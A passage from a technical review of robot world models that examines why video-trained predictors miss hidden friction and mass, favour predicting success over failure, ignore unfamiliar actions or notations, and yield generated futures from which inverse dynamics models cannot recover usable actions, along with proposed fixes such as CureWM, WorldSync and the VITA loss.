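Here *m* is the block's mass, *v* its speed at release, *d* the distance it slides, *μ* the coefficient of friction and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². With μ = 0.5 the block slides about 0.10 metres, and with μ = 0.25 about 0.20 metres. A thin layer of wax could cause this difference without changing the image. A model given only the first image and the push receives the same input in both cases, so it has no basis for predicting different distances.

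A prior can only give the probability of each outcome. If half of the similar blocks in the training videos slid 0.10 metres and the other half 0.20, the prediction with the smallest average squared error would be 0.15 metres, which is wrong for every block. A generator that picks one of the two distances at random would be right half the time. More videos of other blocks would improve the estimate of the probabilities, but they would not show whether the block on the table is the kind that slides 0.10 metres or 0.20.

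Watching the block move does reveal the coefficient of friction, μ. A tenth of a second after release, the block has travelled about 7.5 centimetres if μ = 0.5 and 8.8 if μ = 0.25. The model needs at least three positions, since two give the speed and a third shows how quickly the block is slowing. Two were enough for the planets in the study by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues only because the strength of gravity was the same in every orbit.

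Some physical properties can't be learned from video alone. The block decelerates at μg, so, as Li, Zhang and colleagues point out, watching it slide reveals only the product of the friction coefficient μ and gravitational acceleration g. On Earth, g is known, so μ can be calculated. But the block's mass cancels out of the equation, so the robot has to lift the block or push it with a known force to find its mass. If the block is at rest, even a long video shows neither its mass nor its friction.

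Friction can affect whether an object slides or topples, as well as how far it moves. *Physically Viable World Models* (2026) describes a test in which a robot arm pushes a free-standing wall, which slides or topples depending on the friction of the floor and the height of contact. Similarly, if a mug has a base 8 centimetres wide and a gripper slowly pushes it at a height of 10 centimetres, it tips at a force of 0.4 times its weight and slides at μ times its weight, where μ is the coefficient of friction. The mug therefore slides if μ = 0.25 and tips if μ = 0.5.

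### Tests that change mass and friction

Researchers have measured the effects of appearance shifts far better than the effects of physical shifts. Maes and colleagues, for example, built a platform that can vary mass, friction and gravity, but their main results cover only colour, size and shape.

The cleanest physical test for a planner is in *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues, 2026). They used DUET-DINO, a variant of V-JEPA 2-AC with DINOv3 features, to push a box to a target with a real arm, and it succeeded in 86.7% of 30 trials. Success fell to 0% when they hid a weight in the box, which moved its centre of mass to the right without changing its appearance. The same forward push then turned the box, and a trial counted as a success only if the box stayed within about 25 degrees of its original orientation. When they put a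 cloth under half of the track to increase friction on one side, the planner succeeded in 3.3% of trials. The cloth was visible, so its appearance may have contributed to that result, but appearance can't explain the failures with the hidden weight.

Imitating demonstrations without predicting the future didn't help either. In a simulated version of the hidden-weight test, success fell from 96.0% to 0% for Diffusion Policy, which works this way, and from 85.3% to 0% for DUET-DINO. The real robot could still do the task with the hidden weight, reaching 90% success after its world model adapted to three practice episodes. In *ε-WM* (2026), a 62% drop in a robot arm's joint friction likewise left one model's predictions 23.7 centimetres off after 40 steps, compared with 6.5 centimetres for a model that adapts to its errors.

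For WAMs, the main evidence comes from Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboTwin-Phys*. They added 13 randomly varied attributes to RoboTwin's tasks. An object's mass ranged from an eighth of its normal value to four times that value, friction ranged from 0.01 to 1.25, and the damping of joints varied as well. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Model | Type | Randomized appearance and layout | Physical attributes also varied | Points lost |
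|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | WAM | 91.78 | 44.24 | 47.5 |
| Motus | WAM | 87.02 | 39.60 | 47.4 |
| FACT | WAM | 86.60 | 39.14 | 47.5 |
| π0.5 | VLA | 76.76 | 31.60 | 45.2 |
| Galaxea-VLA | VLA | 92.80 | 37.82 | 55.0 |

Every model's success rate fell by more than half. The WAMs kept 45% to 48% of their original success rate and the two VLAs kept 41%, so any advantage from video prediction was small.

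However, the loss can't all be attributed to physics. The 13 attributes include the camera's position, the height of the table and the size of the objects, and Zhang, Ye and colleagues don't report the effect of each attribute separately. Small camera changes alone eliminated most of LingBot-VA's success. The scores for randomized appearance also come from public results rather than the same test runs. Zhang, Ye and colleagues did check that an expert planner could complete every trial, so a solution existed, but this doesn't show that a policy could tell from its cameras which solution it needed.

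### Building the physics in

If video doesn't reliably teach a law, designers can write one into the model. A Hamiltonian neural network, for instance, conserves energy by construction. It learns a single function H(q, p), the total energy of a system with positions *q* and momenta *p*, and derives all motion from two equations of classical mechanics:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p  and  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Along any predicted path, the energy then changes at the rate

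dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

so it stays constant, apart from small numerical errors. The guarantee applies to whatever energy function the network has learned, which may be the wrong one. It also assumes that no energy enters or leaves the system, whereas motors add energy and friction removes it. Without an extra term for friction, such a model would predict that the block slides forever.

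A differentiable simulator uses hand-written equations for motion and contact, with parameters that a training algorithm can adjust. The algorithm calculates how each parameter affects the prediction error and changes the parameters to reduce that error. If the simulator predicts that the block will slide 0.10 metres and it slides 0.20, the algorithm lowers the friction coefficient μ from 0.5 to 0.25. Suliga and colleagues describe PIN-WM as a world model that fits inertia, friction and bounciness this way.

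The predictions always follow the simulator's equations, but those equations have to describe the scene accurately. A simulator with one friction value for the whole table can't reproduce the way a cloth on one side makes the box turn, whatever value the algorithm chooses. Suliga and colleagues ran their cloth test only on the real robot because they couldn't reproduce the uneven friction accurately in their simulator.

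Object-centred models replace the image with a list of objects, each with a position, velocity and other properties, and can apply the same interaction rule to every pair. If the list is fixed, objects can't vanish between steps, as cubes sometimes did in the videos that Xue and colleagues generated. The same rule can also handle more objects than the training scenes contained. These benefits depend on the model dividing the image into the right objects, which is hard for water or cloth. When the division is right, the structure can make the physical law easier to find. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues, who built Newton's laws of motion into a network of this general kind and recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data.

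None of these designs can supply the friction coefficient, μ, of a block that the robot has never seen move. Suppose the robot has to make the block stop 0.20 metres away. It uses the exact law, v = √(2μgd), but assumes that μ = 0.5, so it releases the block at 1.4 m/s. If μ is really 0.25, the block slides 0.40 metres, twice as far as intended and perhaps off the table. The robot could correct the error by watching the block's motion while still holding it, but not after letting go.

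## Do the models respond correctly to actions that the demonstrators never took?

A forward model can fail on an unfamiliar action even when the room and objects are familiar. Planners and learned simulators depend on predictions for such actions, because a planner tries many action sequences, most of them bad, and a policy practising in a simulator makes mistakes that no demonstrator made. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes existing robot datasets as heavily biased towards success, with few failures or off-target contacts.

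In all fifty recordings, the gripper closed around the mug's handle and the mug rose with it. A model could predict every recording correctly by learning that a mug rises after a gripper closes near it, whatever the exact command was. If the gripper were instead commanded to stop 2 centimetres short of the handle, close and lift, the fingers would close on air and the mug would stay on the table, but that model would still show the mug rising.

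### How a model can learn to ignore the action

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, express the problem in one equation. If π(a | o) is the probability that the demonstrators take action *a* in scene *o*, the outcomes in the recordings follow

p_π(o′ | o) = Σ p(o′ | o, a) × π(a | o)

where the sum runs over all actions. The left side is an ordinary video predictor, which doesn't depend on the action. Where the demonstrators nearly always do the same thing, one term dominates the sum, and the video predictor gives almost the same answer as a correct forward model. Training on these recordings then does little to favour the forward model.

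*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a model is trained to predict success or failure and every scene in the data comes with only one action, the training loss can't distinguish models that use the action from models that ignore it. For each model that uses the action, there is another that ignores it and has exactly the same loss. The proof doesn't show that a real network will ignore the action, because the network may learn about one scene from similar ones.

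Ignoring the action becomes costly when the data contain two attempts that start from the same scene, one that lifts the mug and one that misses. A model that ignores the action has to give both attempts the same probability of success, *s*. Its logarithmic loss on the pair is

−log s − log(1 − s)

This is smallest at s = 0.5, where it equals 2 log 2, or about 1.39. A model that uses the action can bring the loss close to zero.

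To test whether trained models neglect the action, Nam and colleagues held the scene fixed, replaced the recorded action with others and measured how much the model's prediction changed. In Push-T, the block-pushing task, experts almost always move the agent towards the block when the two are far apart. The model's predictions changed less in regions where the experts' actions varied this little. Low sensitivity doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong, but the model also did badly on Avoid-T, a new task in which the agent has to move around the same canvas without touching the block.

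Avoid-T is one of eight new tasks that the researchers built from four existing ones. In these tasks, each position and each action is common in the training data, but many combinations of the two are rare. The researchers also gave some models the true positions of all objects instead of images, to rule out errors in reading the scene. These models planned as well as before, or better, on tasks that only required movement through free space, but they did worse on tasks that required contact. On the contact tasks, their prediction errors often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand.

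Models generalize more easily to free movement because "five centimetres right" has the same effect almost anywhere above the table. During contact, the effect of a command depends on exactly where the fingers are, and shifting them by two centimetres can determine whether the mug moves.

### Tests with actions that should fail

*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model trained mostly on successes multiplies how likely a future looks from the scene alone by how well it fits the action. Suppose the scene makes a lifted mug 50 times as likely as an empty gripper, while the action makes the empty gripper 10 times as likely. The model would still favor the lifted mug by 5 to 1.

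They define **optimism bias** as the probability that a model predicts success when the action would really fail:

OB = P(predicted success | the action fails in reality)

Their benchmark measures failure preservation, defined as 1 − OB. The tests start from successful recordings of a humanoid robot and of two-handed tasks, and change the actions in one of six ways. The hand may grip too weakly, release the object early or open before the arm arrives, or the arm may shake during contact, tilt its wrist or overshoot the object. A vision-language model compares late frames from the predictions for the original and altered actions. If the object is in the same state in most of these frames, the prediction for the altered actions counts as biased. The model's judgments matched those of human annotators in 87.8% of cases.

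The six tested configurations that take motor commands preserved between 12.8% and 48.7% of failures. Six that take text instructions preserved between 30.8% and 87.2%, but their test was easier because the instructions described the failure in words, for example by saying that the robot releases an apple too early.

DreamDojo, a robot world model that learned from human videos, shows how training on more successes can affect the bias. The table gives its scores in per cent before and after further training on recordings of the GR-1 humanoid:

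| Model | Completes the task with normal actions | Preserves failures |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| The same, after GR-1 training | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| The same, after GR-1 training | 92.0 | 12.8 |

The extra training made both models far better at showing the task done properly, but neither became better at predicting failure. The smaller model's score for failures fell by half, though some of that fall may come from the scoring. Before the extra training, this model rarely showed the task completed even when given the right actions, so its two predictions may have differed because both were poor. The judge would count such a difference as a preserved failure.

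A bigger problem is that Yang and colleagues assume every altered action must fail, but they never executed any of them. Xu and colleagues ran the same six kinds of alteration in LIBERO, at several strengths, and the robot still completed the task in 1,196 of 1,680 trials. At the greatest strength, it succeeded in 178 of 336. The robots and tasks differ from MiraBench's, so these figures can't be used to correct its scores, but they show that a model that predicts success after an altered action is sometimes right.

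Xu and colleagues therefore based their main tests on sequences that had failed when executed. They tested four released models from two families, Cosmos Policy and Ctrl-World. Ctrl-World is a video generator that takes robot actions as input. On LIBERO's Goal suite, Cosmos Policy rated 79% of 484 failed sequences above 0.5. The average value it assigned was 0.601 for failed sequences and 0.603 for their successful counterparts, so the value contained almost no information about whether the action would work.

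On ALOHA, a two-armed robot, the researchers froze the actions, reversed their order or opened both grippers. Each change shifted Cosmos Policy's predicted value by less than 0.01. They didn't execute these sequences, so the result shows only that the predicted value barely responds to the action.

Ctrl-World doesn't predict a value, so Xu and colleagues checked whether its predicted images were closer to a recorded success or a recorded failure. After the model was trained on successful demonstrations of a real arm moving a cup, its predictions for 65 of 71 failed attempts were closer to the success. This measure somewhat exaggerates the model's bias toward success. In a smaller test, it classified 13 of 15 predictions for failing actions as successes, while a majority of the three human raters did so for only 8.

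### The arm's path and the object's response

A wrong prediction need not show success. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, found models that left the object almost where it started, even when the gripper had really pushed or turned it. They took successful grasps in a simulator, shifted or rotated them or changed when the gripper closed, and recorded the results. They then compared five released models with a "prediction" that simply repeats the opening frame. These are the average errors in pixels for that baseline and three of the models:

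| Model | Error in the object's motion | Error in the gripper's motion |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated opening frame | 9.38 | 9.47 |
| LingBot-VA | 9.60 | 9.63 |
| Cosmos3 Edge | 8.40 | 7.42 |
| Cosmos3 Nano | 9.07 | 5.87 |

Cosmos3 Edge had the lowest object error of the five models, but it was only 10.4% better than a still picture. Cosmos3 Nano was much better than the still picture for the gripper's motion, but hardly better for the object's. It had learned a good deal about how commands move the gripper but little about how the gripper affects the objects it touches. The models had not been trained on these simulated scenes, so unfamiliar images may account for part of the error.

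Predictions of the arm itself also get worse when the actions are unusual. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WorldEcho, a test built from 1,750 action sequences across RoboTwin's 50 tasks. Some sequences repeat a demonstration. Others start an expert's actions from a different state, alter them slightly, come from a learned policy or sample the wider range of feasible movements. The researchers ran every sequence in the simulator to obtain the true outcome, then used an inverse dynamics model to recover the gripper's path from the generated video. On videos from the simulator, this method located the gripper to within 3.3 millimetres on average.

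Six models trained only on expert demonstrations all did worse on actions that the demonstrators never took. The error in the gripper's path, which combines position and rotation, rose by 0.010 to 0.035 metres. The share of videos with visible defects, such as a broken or missing arm, rose by 3.5 to 7.2 percentage points. Some of the remaining videos looked plausible but showed a movement that did not match the command.

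WorldEcho doesn't score what happens to the objects. A model could correctly show the gripper closing 2 centimetres short of the mug's handle, earn a perfect score for the gripper's path, and still show the mug rising. A reliable simulator needs good results on WorldEcho, but those results don't rule out success bias.

### Do failure data teach effects or pessimism?

Adding failures to the training data might only make the model predict worse outcomes for every action. That would reduce optimism bias without helping a planner tell a good grasp from a bad one. Cosmos Policy already behaves this way on LIBERO's suite of long tasks. Xu and colleagues found that it gives a value above 0.5 to only 2.5% of failing sequences, but also to only 0.3% of successful ones.

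CureWM, a proposed repair, creates alternatives to successful demonstrations. It keeps the actions up to a chosen moment, changes the rest by varying amounts, and executes the new sequence to see whether it still succeeds. The model then trains on the failures and the surviving successes along with its original data, with no change to its design or training objective. For LIBERO, this added 242 failures and 580 successes.

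To find out which failures help, Xu and colleagues compared 140 failures made this way with 140 that came from running the policy until it failed. Both versions used the same successful replays, the same number of failures per task and the same amount of training. All three models in the table faced the same 484 failing sequences and their successful counterparts:

| Failures added to training | Failing actions valued above 0.5, % | Mean value of failing actions | Mean value of successful actions | Difference |
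|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the official data | 79.3 | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| From running the policy | 66.9 | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| From altered demonstrations | 46.9 | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

Training on the policy's own failures lowered the model's values for good and bad actions by similar amounts, while training on altered demonstrations lowered them mainly for bad actions. This fits the argument about pairs, since each altered sequence shares its beginning with a successful one. However, the test failures were made with the same six kinds of alteration as the altered demonstrations, which gave training on those demonstrations an advantage. The two training sets also differed in when and how the attempts failed.

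With longer training, CureWM increased the difference to 0.282. The chance that a random successful sequence received a higher value than a random failing one rose from 49.5%, about what guessing would give, to 74.3%. The model could have achieved some of this gain by learning that tilted wrists usually mean failure, whatever happens next. To check, Xu and colleagues compared only sequences with the same kind and strength of alteration. The chance still rose from 53.7% to 71.4%, so the model had become somewhat better at telling successes from failures among similarly altered sequences.

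The model still wrongly rated some successful sequences as failures. The share of successful sequences it misrated rose from 31.0% to 38.0%, and for tilted wrists it rose from 35.0% to 68.4%.

Checking the outcomes was important. When the researchers instead labelled every altered sequence as a failure, the model appeared better on its training failures, giving a high value to only 10.3% of them, compared with 16.9% for CureWM. But its average value for successful actions in the same data was just 0.147, and it was much worse than CureWM at separating success from failure on new sequences.

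Zhao and colleagues use a measure that general pessimism can't improve. They take pairs of executions that start from the same image but involve different actions, A and B. If I_A and I_B are the recorded futures and Î_A and Î_B the predicted ones, the error is the average of

((Î_B − Î_A) − (I_B − I_A))²

over all pixels and frames. Adding the same change to both predictions leaves their difference unaltered, so a model can reduce this error only by changing how its predictions depend on the action. On 100 such pairs, Cosmos3 Nano scored 7.35 as released, which was worse than the 6.06 for repeating the opening frame. After training on a mixture of failed and successful simulated interactions, it scored 4.34. Two extra training objectives, which emphasize the contact area and track points on the object's surface, reduced the error only slightly further, to 4.17.

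Replacing half of a training set of successful holds with attempts in which the gripper closed without securing the object reduced object error on such attempts by 18.0%, but raised error during successful holding by about 3%. A model trained mostly on failures might therefore wrongly predict that a properly grasped mug will slip out of the gripper.

Chen and colleagues' fix, WorldSync, first broadens the range of actions in the training data. It then trains the model on pairs of recordings with the same opening image but different actions, so that the difference between its predictions matches the real difference. In a test on ten tasks, broader data reduced the combined error for path and visible defects from 0.0352 to 0.0264. Adding the paired training reduced it to 0.0214, and adding an objective that makes the video features encode the gripper's movement reduced it to 0.0193.

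Broader data also helped all six other models that Chen and colleagues tested. The added recordings covered the same categories of action as WorldEcho, so this shows that covering more actions helps, not that the models can extrapolate beyond them. A simpler way to widen coverage is to replay demonstrations with random noise. For each task, *World Action Planner* (2026) uses 40 clean recordings, 40 with moderate noise and 20 with stronger noise.

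### How far the repairs carry over

CureWM's gains shrink as the tests move away from its training examples. Xu and colleagues added altered demonstrations only from LIBERO's Goal suite. The chance of ranking a success above a failure rose from 52.2% to 62.9% on the Spatial suite and from 46.6% to 58.7% on the Object suite. It stayed at about 49% on the long tasks. The Goal results also involve mostly familiar demonstrations, since only 53 of the 484 test failures came from demonstrations absent from the official training data.

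Transfer between kinds of mistake was also uneven. When the researchers left weak grips or early releases out of the added data, the model's optimism about them still fell, but when they left out tilted wrists, its optimism on one set of tilted-wrist failures rose from 57.6% to 69.7%.

The repair worked on a real robot arm for the task it was trained on. In two rounds of tests with a cup, Ctrl-World predicted something closer to success for 27 of 30 failing actions before the repair and 10 of 30 after it. In the first round, predictions changed much less for successful actions than for failing ones, so a general shift toward predicting failure can't explain the result. But when Xu and colleagues repaired the model on the cup and then adapted it to picking up a cube, the benefit was small and they could not establish that the repair had transferred.

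Zhao and colleagues report that, in the simulator, their full method reduced Cosmos3 Nano's object error by 35.0% for objects absent from the added training data and by 24.0% for objects included in it. On real robot videos, they measured only how closely the predicted images matched the recordings. The match improved modestly, but a sharper background or a better-placed arm could produce that improvement without a more accurate mug. With the same method, DreamDojo's object error rose from 9.57 to 11.62 pixels, although its gripper error fell.

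Better predictions don't necessarily lead to better control. Chen and colleagues used WorldSync as a simulator for improving policies on four real tasks. The resulting policies succeeded 12 to 24 percentage points more often than those improved with a version of Ctrl-World trained on expert data. For example, success at putting two pens in a holder rose from 72% to 88% with WorldSync and fell to 64% with Ctrl-World. Each figure comes from 25 trials, so its margin of error is up to about 20 points either way. The two simulators also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wider action coverage.

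Repairing a WAM's predictions can damage its policy, because the same network produces both. Xu and colleagues trained Cosmos Policy on altered grasps in RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks. Its predicted values became about four times as sensitive to the action, but it opened a drawer in 17 of 30 trials, down from 28, and closed a double door in 23, down from 30. One cause seems to be that the network was also learning to reproduce the failed actions. When the researchers removed those actions from the policy's training objective, door closing recovered fully and drawer opening rose only to 20 of 30, but almost three-quarters of the gain in sensitivity disappeared. Longer training also restored most of the lost success.

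### The same commands in another notation

Even an action that the demonstrators took can be unfamiliar to a model if the command is written in a different format. A command may give a joint's target angle or the change from its current angle. For a joint at 30 degrees, "go to 35 degrees" and "move by 5 degrees" mean the same thing. Both conventions are common in robotics, and engineers usually choose the one that suits the robot's controller.

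Karim and Chlon (2026), in *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written*, trained a small network to predict the latent of an image four seconds ahead from the current image's latent and a sequence of commands. The training commands were all written as absolute targets. The researchers then tested whether the network could identify which of 32 command sequences leads to a given future, where random guessing is correct 3.1% of the time. On recordings of a two-armed robot opening a cabinet, the network was correct 53.1% of the time with absolute targets, but only 15.4% of the time when they rewrote the same commands as offsets.

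Rewriting the commands as offsets loses no information, because an offset is the target minus the current position. Karim and Chlon checked this by reconstructing each notation from the other. When the current state was also given, the reconstruction had an R² of 0.996, where 1 is perfect. From the commands alone, R² was only 0.757, since the target of "move by 5 degrees" depends on where the joint is now. The network had the information it needed to interpret the offsets, but its training had never rewarded it for combining them with the arm's position, so it would have treated an offset of 5 degrees much like a target of 5 degrees.

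When the researchers added examples in the original notation, increasing the training set from 150 to 1,200, the network became more accurate with absolute targets, but its predictions for the two notations agreed no better than before.

Training on both notations recovered most of the lost ability. The network then chose correctly 40.1% of the time with offsets and 44.3% with absolute targets, about 9 points below its original score. Its average training loss rewards accuracy in each notation separately and doesn't require the two predictions to match. Adding a penalty for disagreement barely changed the success rates but raised the lowest agreement between paired predictions from 0.78 to 0.995, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

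On Push-T, averaging the loss over both notations was not enough to make the predictions for equivalent commands match. Their mean agreement was only 0.63 after one step, and by the second step the worst pair pointed in partly opposite directions, with an agreement of −0.35. The likely reason is that the network was already poor at this task. Even in its original notation, it ranked the true future 66th out of 384 on average. When neither prediction is close to the truth, both can improve on average while remaining wrong in different ways.

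The disagreement penalty raised mean agreement on Push-T to 0.95 after one step. It also made the network less accurate with absolute targets, where the true future's rank fell from 66th to 79th. Karim and Chlon used a small network, a fixed image encoder and three training runs, and they didn't control a robot, so we don't know how large the effect would be in a large video generator. Chen and colleagues avoid mixing notations in WorldSync by converting both simulated and real recordings to changes in the gripper's position and orientation.

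## Why can a plausible predicted future still lead to the wrong action?

When an explicit WAM first generates a video of the predicted future, an inverse dynamics model (IDM) has to estimate from the frames how far the gripper moved, how it turned and whether its fingers opened or closed. The robot's controller then works out the joint movements. *TC-IDM* (2026), which proposes an IDM centred on the gripper, describes a "last-mile" gap between a visual plan and an action that a robot can execute.

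Errors that a viewer would hardly notice can matter at this step. Suppose an image 224 pixels wide shows a metre of table, so each pixel covers about 4.5 millimetres. If the predicted gripper is four pixels too far to the left, the command is off by 1.8 centimetres, and the fingers may miss the mug's handle. Distance from the camera is even harder to recover. A gripper that appears 20 pixels wide from a metre away grows by only one pixel when it moves five centimetres closer.

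### Why training on pixels favours the background

Video generators usually train by minimizing an error averaged over the whole image or, as in LingBot-VA, over the whole latent. Each part of the picture therefore counts in proportion to its area, regardless of how much it matters to the task.

Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the gripper fills 2% of the image. One prediction gets the gripper badly wrong, with an error of 0.3 in each of its pixels, and everything else right. Another gets the gripper right but makes the rest of the image slightly too dark, with an error of 0.05 per pixel. Their average squared errors are:

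Wrong gripper: 0.02 × 0.3² = 0.0018

Dark background: 0.98 × 0.05² ≈ 0.0025

Predicting the background too dark adds more to the loss than predicting the gripper wrongly, although only the gripper error would make the robot miss the mug. A perfect generator would avoid both errors, but an imperfect one can lower this loss more by improving slightly across the table than by improving a lot at the fingertips.

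### An inverse model for unfamiliar tasks

Researchers need a reliable way to recover actions from generated video to test whether it is good enough to act on. Otherwise, a failed attempt could be due to either the video or the inverse dynamics model that infers actions from it. *KineBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that one existing inverse dynamics model misplaced the gripper by about 10 centimetres on tasks it hadn't trained on, even with perfect simulator video. A geometric method, which fits the gripper's known 3D shape to each frame, was off by 1.5 to 3 centimetres, but its rotation estimates were still off by about ten degrees.

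In *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) built AoE ("Align Once, Evaluate Everywhere"), an inverse dynamics model meant to work on new tasks without retraining. They trained it on 9,637 hours of recordings, mostly of robots. Its main innovation is how it expresses actions. An inverse dynamics model that outputs 3D poses in the robot's own coordinates has to learn where each robot's base is as well as what the images show, because the same visible movement has different coordinates when the base is somewhere else.

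AoE describes the movement from the camera's point of view. For each arm, it gives the gripper's start and end positions in the image, the change in its distance from the camera, its rotation and the opening of its fingers. If the gripper ends at pixel (u, v) and depth z, its position relative to the camera is

z × K⁻¹ (u, v, 1)ᵀ

where the matrix K describes the camera's optics. Another fixed formula uses the camera's known position to convert the result into the robot's coordinates, so the network doesn't have to learn that conversion.

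On unseen tasks, the camera-space version succeeded in 29.2% of trials, and a version that predicted 3D poses succeeded in 0.0%. The 29.2% equals AoE's score on LIBERO's long tasks, but AoE's average over all four suites is higher. Ten demonstrations raised the two rates only to 37.8% and 2.3%. The 3D version had fitted its training data better, which suggests that it had memorized the coordinate conventions of its training environments. AoE's approach needs a calibrated camera and a gripper that stays in view.

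### Recorded and generated futures of the same tasks

Zhao and colleagues froze AoE and gave it two kinds of video. One was recorded demonstrations of tasks that AoE had never seen. The other came from two video generators, NVIDIA's Cosmos and Wan 2.2, which started from the first image and the instruction. The generators had trained on other LIBERO tasks or, for RoboTwin, on the other half of its 50 tasks. For LIBERO-Plus, they had trained on the standard LIBERO tasks, so only the conditions were new. These are the success rates in per cent when the robot executed the recovered actions:

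| Source of the actions | LIBERO, new tasks | RoboTwin Easy, new tasks | RoboTwin Hard, new tasks | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions, replayed directly | 72.3 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 76.2 |
| Recorded video, through AoE | 57.0 | 65.3 | 60.7 | 47.0 |
| Cosmos video, through AoE | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Wan 2.2 video, through AoE | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The LIBERO-Plus results for recorded data exclude new starting poses, but this hardly affects the comparison. Even the recorded actions don't always work when replayed, so AoE's 57.0% on LIBERO is about four-fifths of what was achievable. With generated video, almost every attempt failed. Even when a trial counted as a success if any of 50 generated videos worked, the LIBERO success rates rose only to 5.9% for Cosmos and 4.6% for Wan 2.2.

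Three raters judged each of 200 videos per source without knowing where it came from or whether it had worked. They found 77.0% of the Cosmos videos plausible, and 67.5% seemed to show the task completed. When the robot executed the actions recovered from the same 200 videos, it completed the task only once. In the failures, Zhao and colleagues found detailed backgrounds but grippers that looked flat, had impossible finger positions or appeared alongside things that weren't in the scene.

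A further experiment edited short clips to test whether such local errors cause failures. In recorded clips, moving the gripper four pixels relative to the object cut success from 75.5% to 23.0%, yet raters found 86.0% of the clips plausible. A background edit of the same size left success at 72.5%. In generated clips, correcting the background raised success from 1.5% to 3.0%. Correcting the gripper raised it to 18.5%, and correcting the whole area where the gripper and object meet raised it to 32.0%. The contact area therefore matters far more than the background, although 68% of the clips still failed after it was corrected.

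### Was the inverse model at fault?

AoE's results give reason to doubt that the generators alone cause the collapse. On LIBERO-Plus, its success rate with noisy recorded images is 0.0%, while directly replaying the actions from the same recordings succeeds in 83.8% of trials. Those images show the correct movement, but AoE can't recover it. Generated frames also have defects, so AoE's sensitivity to defects could explain part of the collapse.

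Zhao and colleagues first tested this on 300 cases in which the recorded actions worked and the gripper was visible. AoE succeeded in 93.7% of these cases with recorded images, but in only 2.0% with generated ones. Compression explains little of this drop, since AoE still succeeded in 91.3% of cases after the recorded images had passed through the generator's VAE. An independent geometric method had a similar drop, from 92.0% with recorded images to 3.0% with generated ones.

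In further tests, two other inverse dynamics models, J-IDM and DreamGen's, replaced AoE. Both had been trained on data similar to the test data, which should have made the task easier. On LIBERO-Plus, J-IDM succeeded in 55.5% of trials with recorded video but only 1.8% with video generated by Wan 2.2. DreamGen's model fell from 54.8% to 0.9%.

The collapse is therefore not specific to AoE. It could still partly reflect a weakness that inverse dynamics models share, since J-IDM and DreamGen's model also failed almost completely on noisy recorded images, scoring 0.9% and 3.6%. But a shared weakness is less likely to be the main cause, because the geometric method failed even though it recovers the gripper's position in a different way.

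The near-zero rates also depend on how unfamiliar the task is. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues gave demonstrations of the target tasks to Cosmos. Success rose from 3.6% with no demonstrations to 18.2% with five per task and 54.2% with fifty, close to the 57.2% from recorded video. *EVA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that a generator fine-tuned on 21 RoboTwin tasks succeeded in 45.8% of trials on those tasks when an inverse dynamics model supplied the actions.

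Success on new tasks can stay well above zero. Liu and colleagues used their geometric method to execute generated videos of 20 simulated tasks, generating new video as the robot proceeded. Wan 2.2 succeeded in 56.3% of trials on familiar tasks and 11.9% on new ones, while CogVideoX, a smaller generator, rose from 46.2% on familiar tasks to 57.8% on new ones. The new tasks closely resembled the old ones, such as opening a box that faces another way, and the two sets differ in difficulty. Changing only the objects and backgrounds lowered Wan 2.2's success rate by only 2.5 points, so its main difficulty was with unfamiliar movements.

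### Penalizing errors in the recovered action

If the problem is that training counts the gripper by its area, the remedy is to count image errors by their effect on the action. Zhao and colleagues do this with the vision-to-action (VITA) loss. During training, they pass both the generated future frame ô′ and the recorded one o′ through the frozen AoE, together with the current frame o. The loss is

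L_VITA = E‖f(o, ô′) − f(o, o′)‖² + E‖f(o, ô′) − v‖²

where E is an average over the training data and over the noise that AoE uses. AoE produces actions by denoising, so f is the direction in which it would move a noisy action, and v is the direction that leads to the action really taken. The first term penalizes a generated frame if AoE recovers a different action from it than from the recorded frame. The second compares the result with the true action, which corrects for some of AoE's own mistakes. AoE stays fixed, and training changes only the generator.

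For a small image error Δ, the first term is roughly ‖JΔ‖², where J measures how much each pixel affects AoE's output. In the earlier example, the misplaced gripper would add a lot to this term, while a darker background would add nothing if it left the recovered action unchanged. Zhao and colleagues add VITA to the ordinary video loss, so background errors still affect the total loss but no longer dominate it.

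On unseen LIBERO tasks, VITA raised the success rate of actions recovered from generated video from 0.3% to 47.0% for Wan 2.2 and from 0.4% to 51.7% for Cosmos. With VITA, Wan 2.2 reached 40.4% and Cosmos 36.4% on RoboTwin's Hard setting, and both reached about 30% on LIBERO-Plus. The share of Wan 2.2 videos that raters judged plausible rose much less, from 75.0% to 88.0%.

Using AoE for both training and evaluation could have inflated these results, because the generator might have learned to produce images from which only AoE can infer the correct actions. However, the other inverse dynamics models also did better on LIBERO-Plus when they used the same Wan 2.2 videos. J-IDM's success rate rose to 26.8%, from 1.8% without VITA, and DreamGen's model reached 30.8%, up from 0.9%. VITA therefore seems to have added usable information about movement to the videos.

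A poorly trained teacher can make a policy worse. Zhao and colleagues trained versions of the teacher, AoE, on less data. VITA made LingBot-VA perform worse on LIBERO-Plus than it did without VITA, until AoE had somewhere between 3,500 and 5,000 hours of training data. Letting AoE keep learning alongside the policy also removed most of the benefit of a better teacher.

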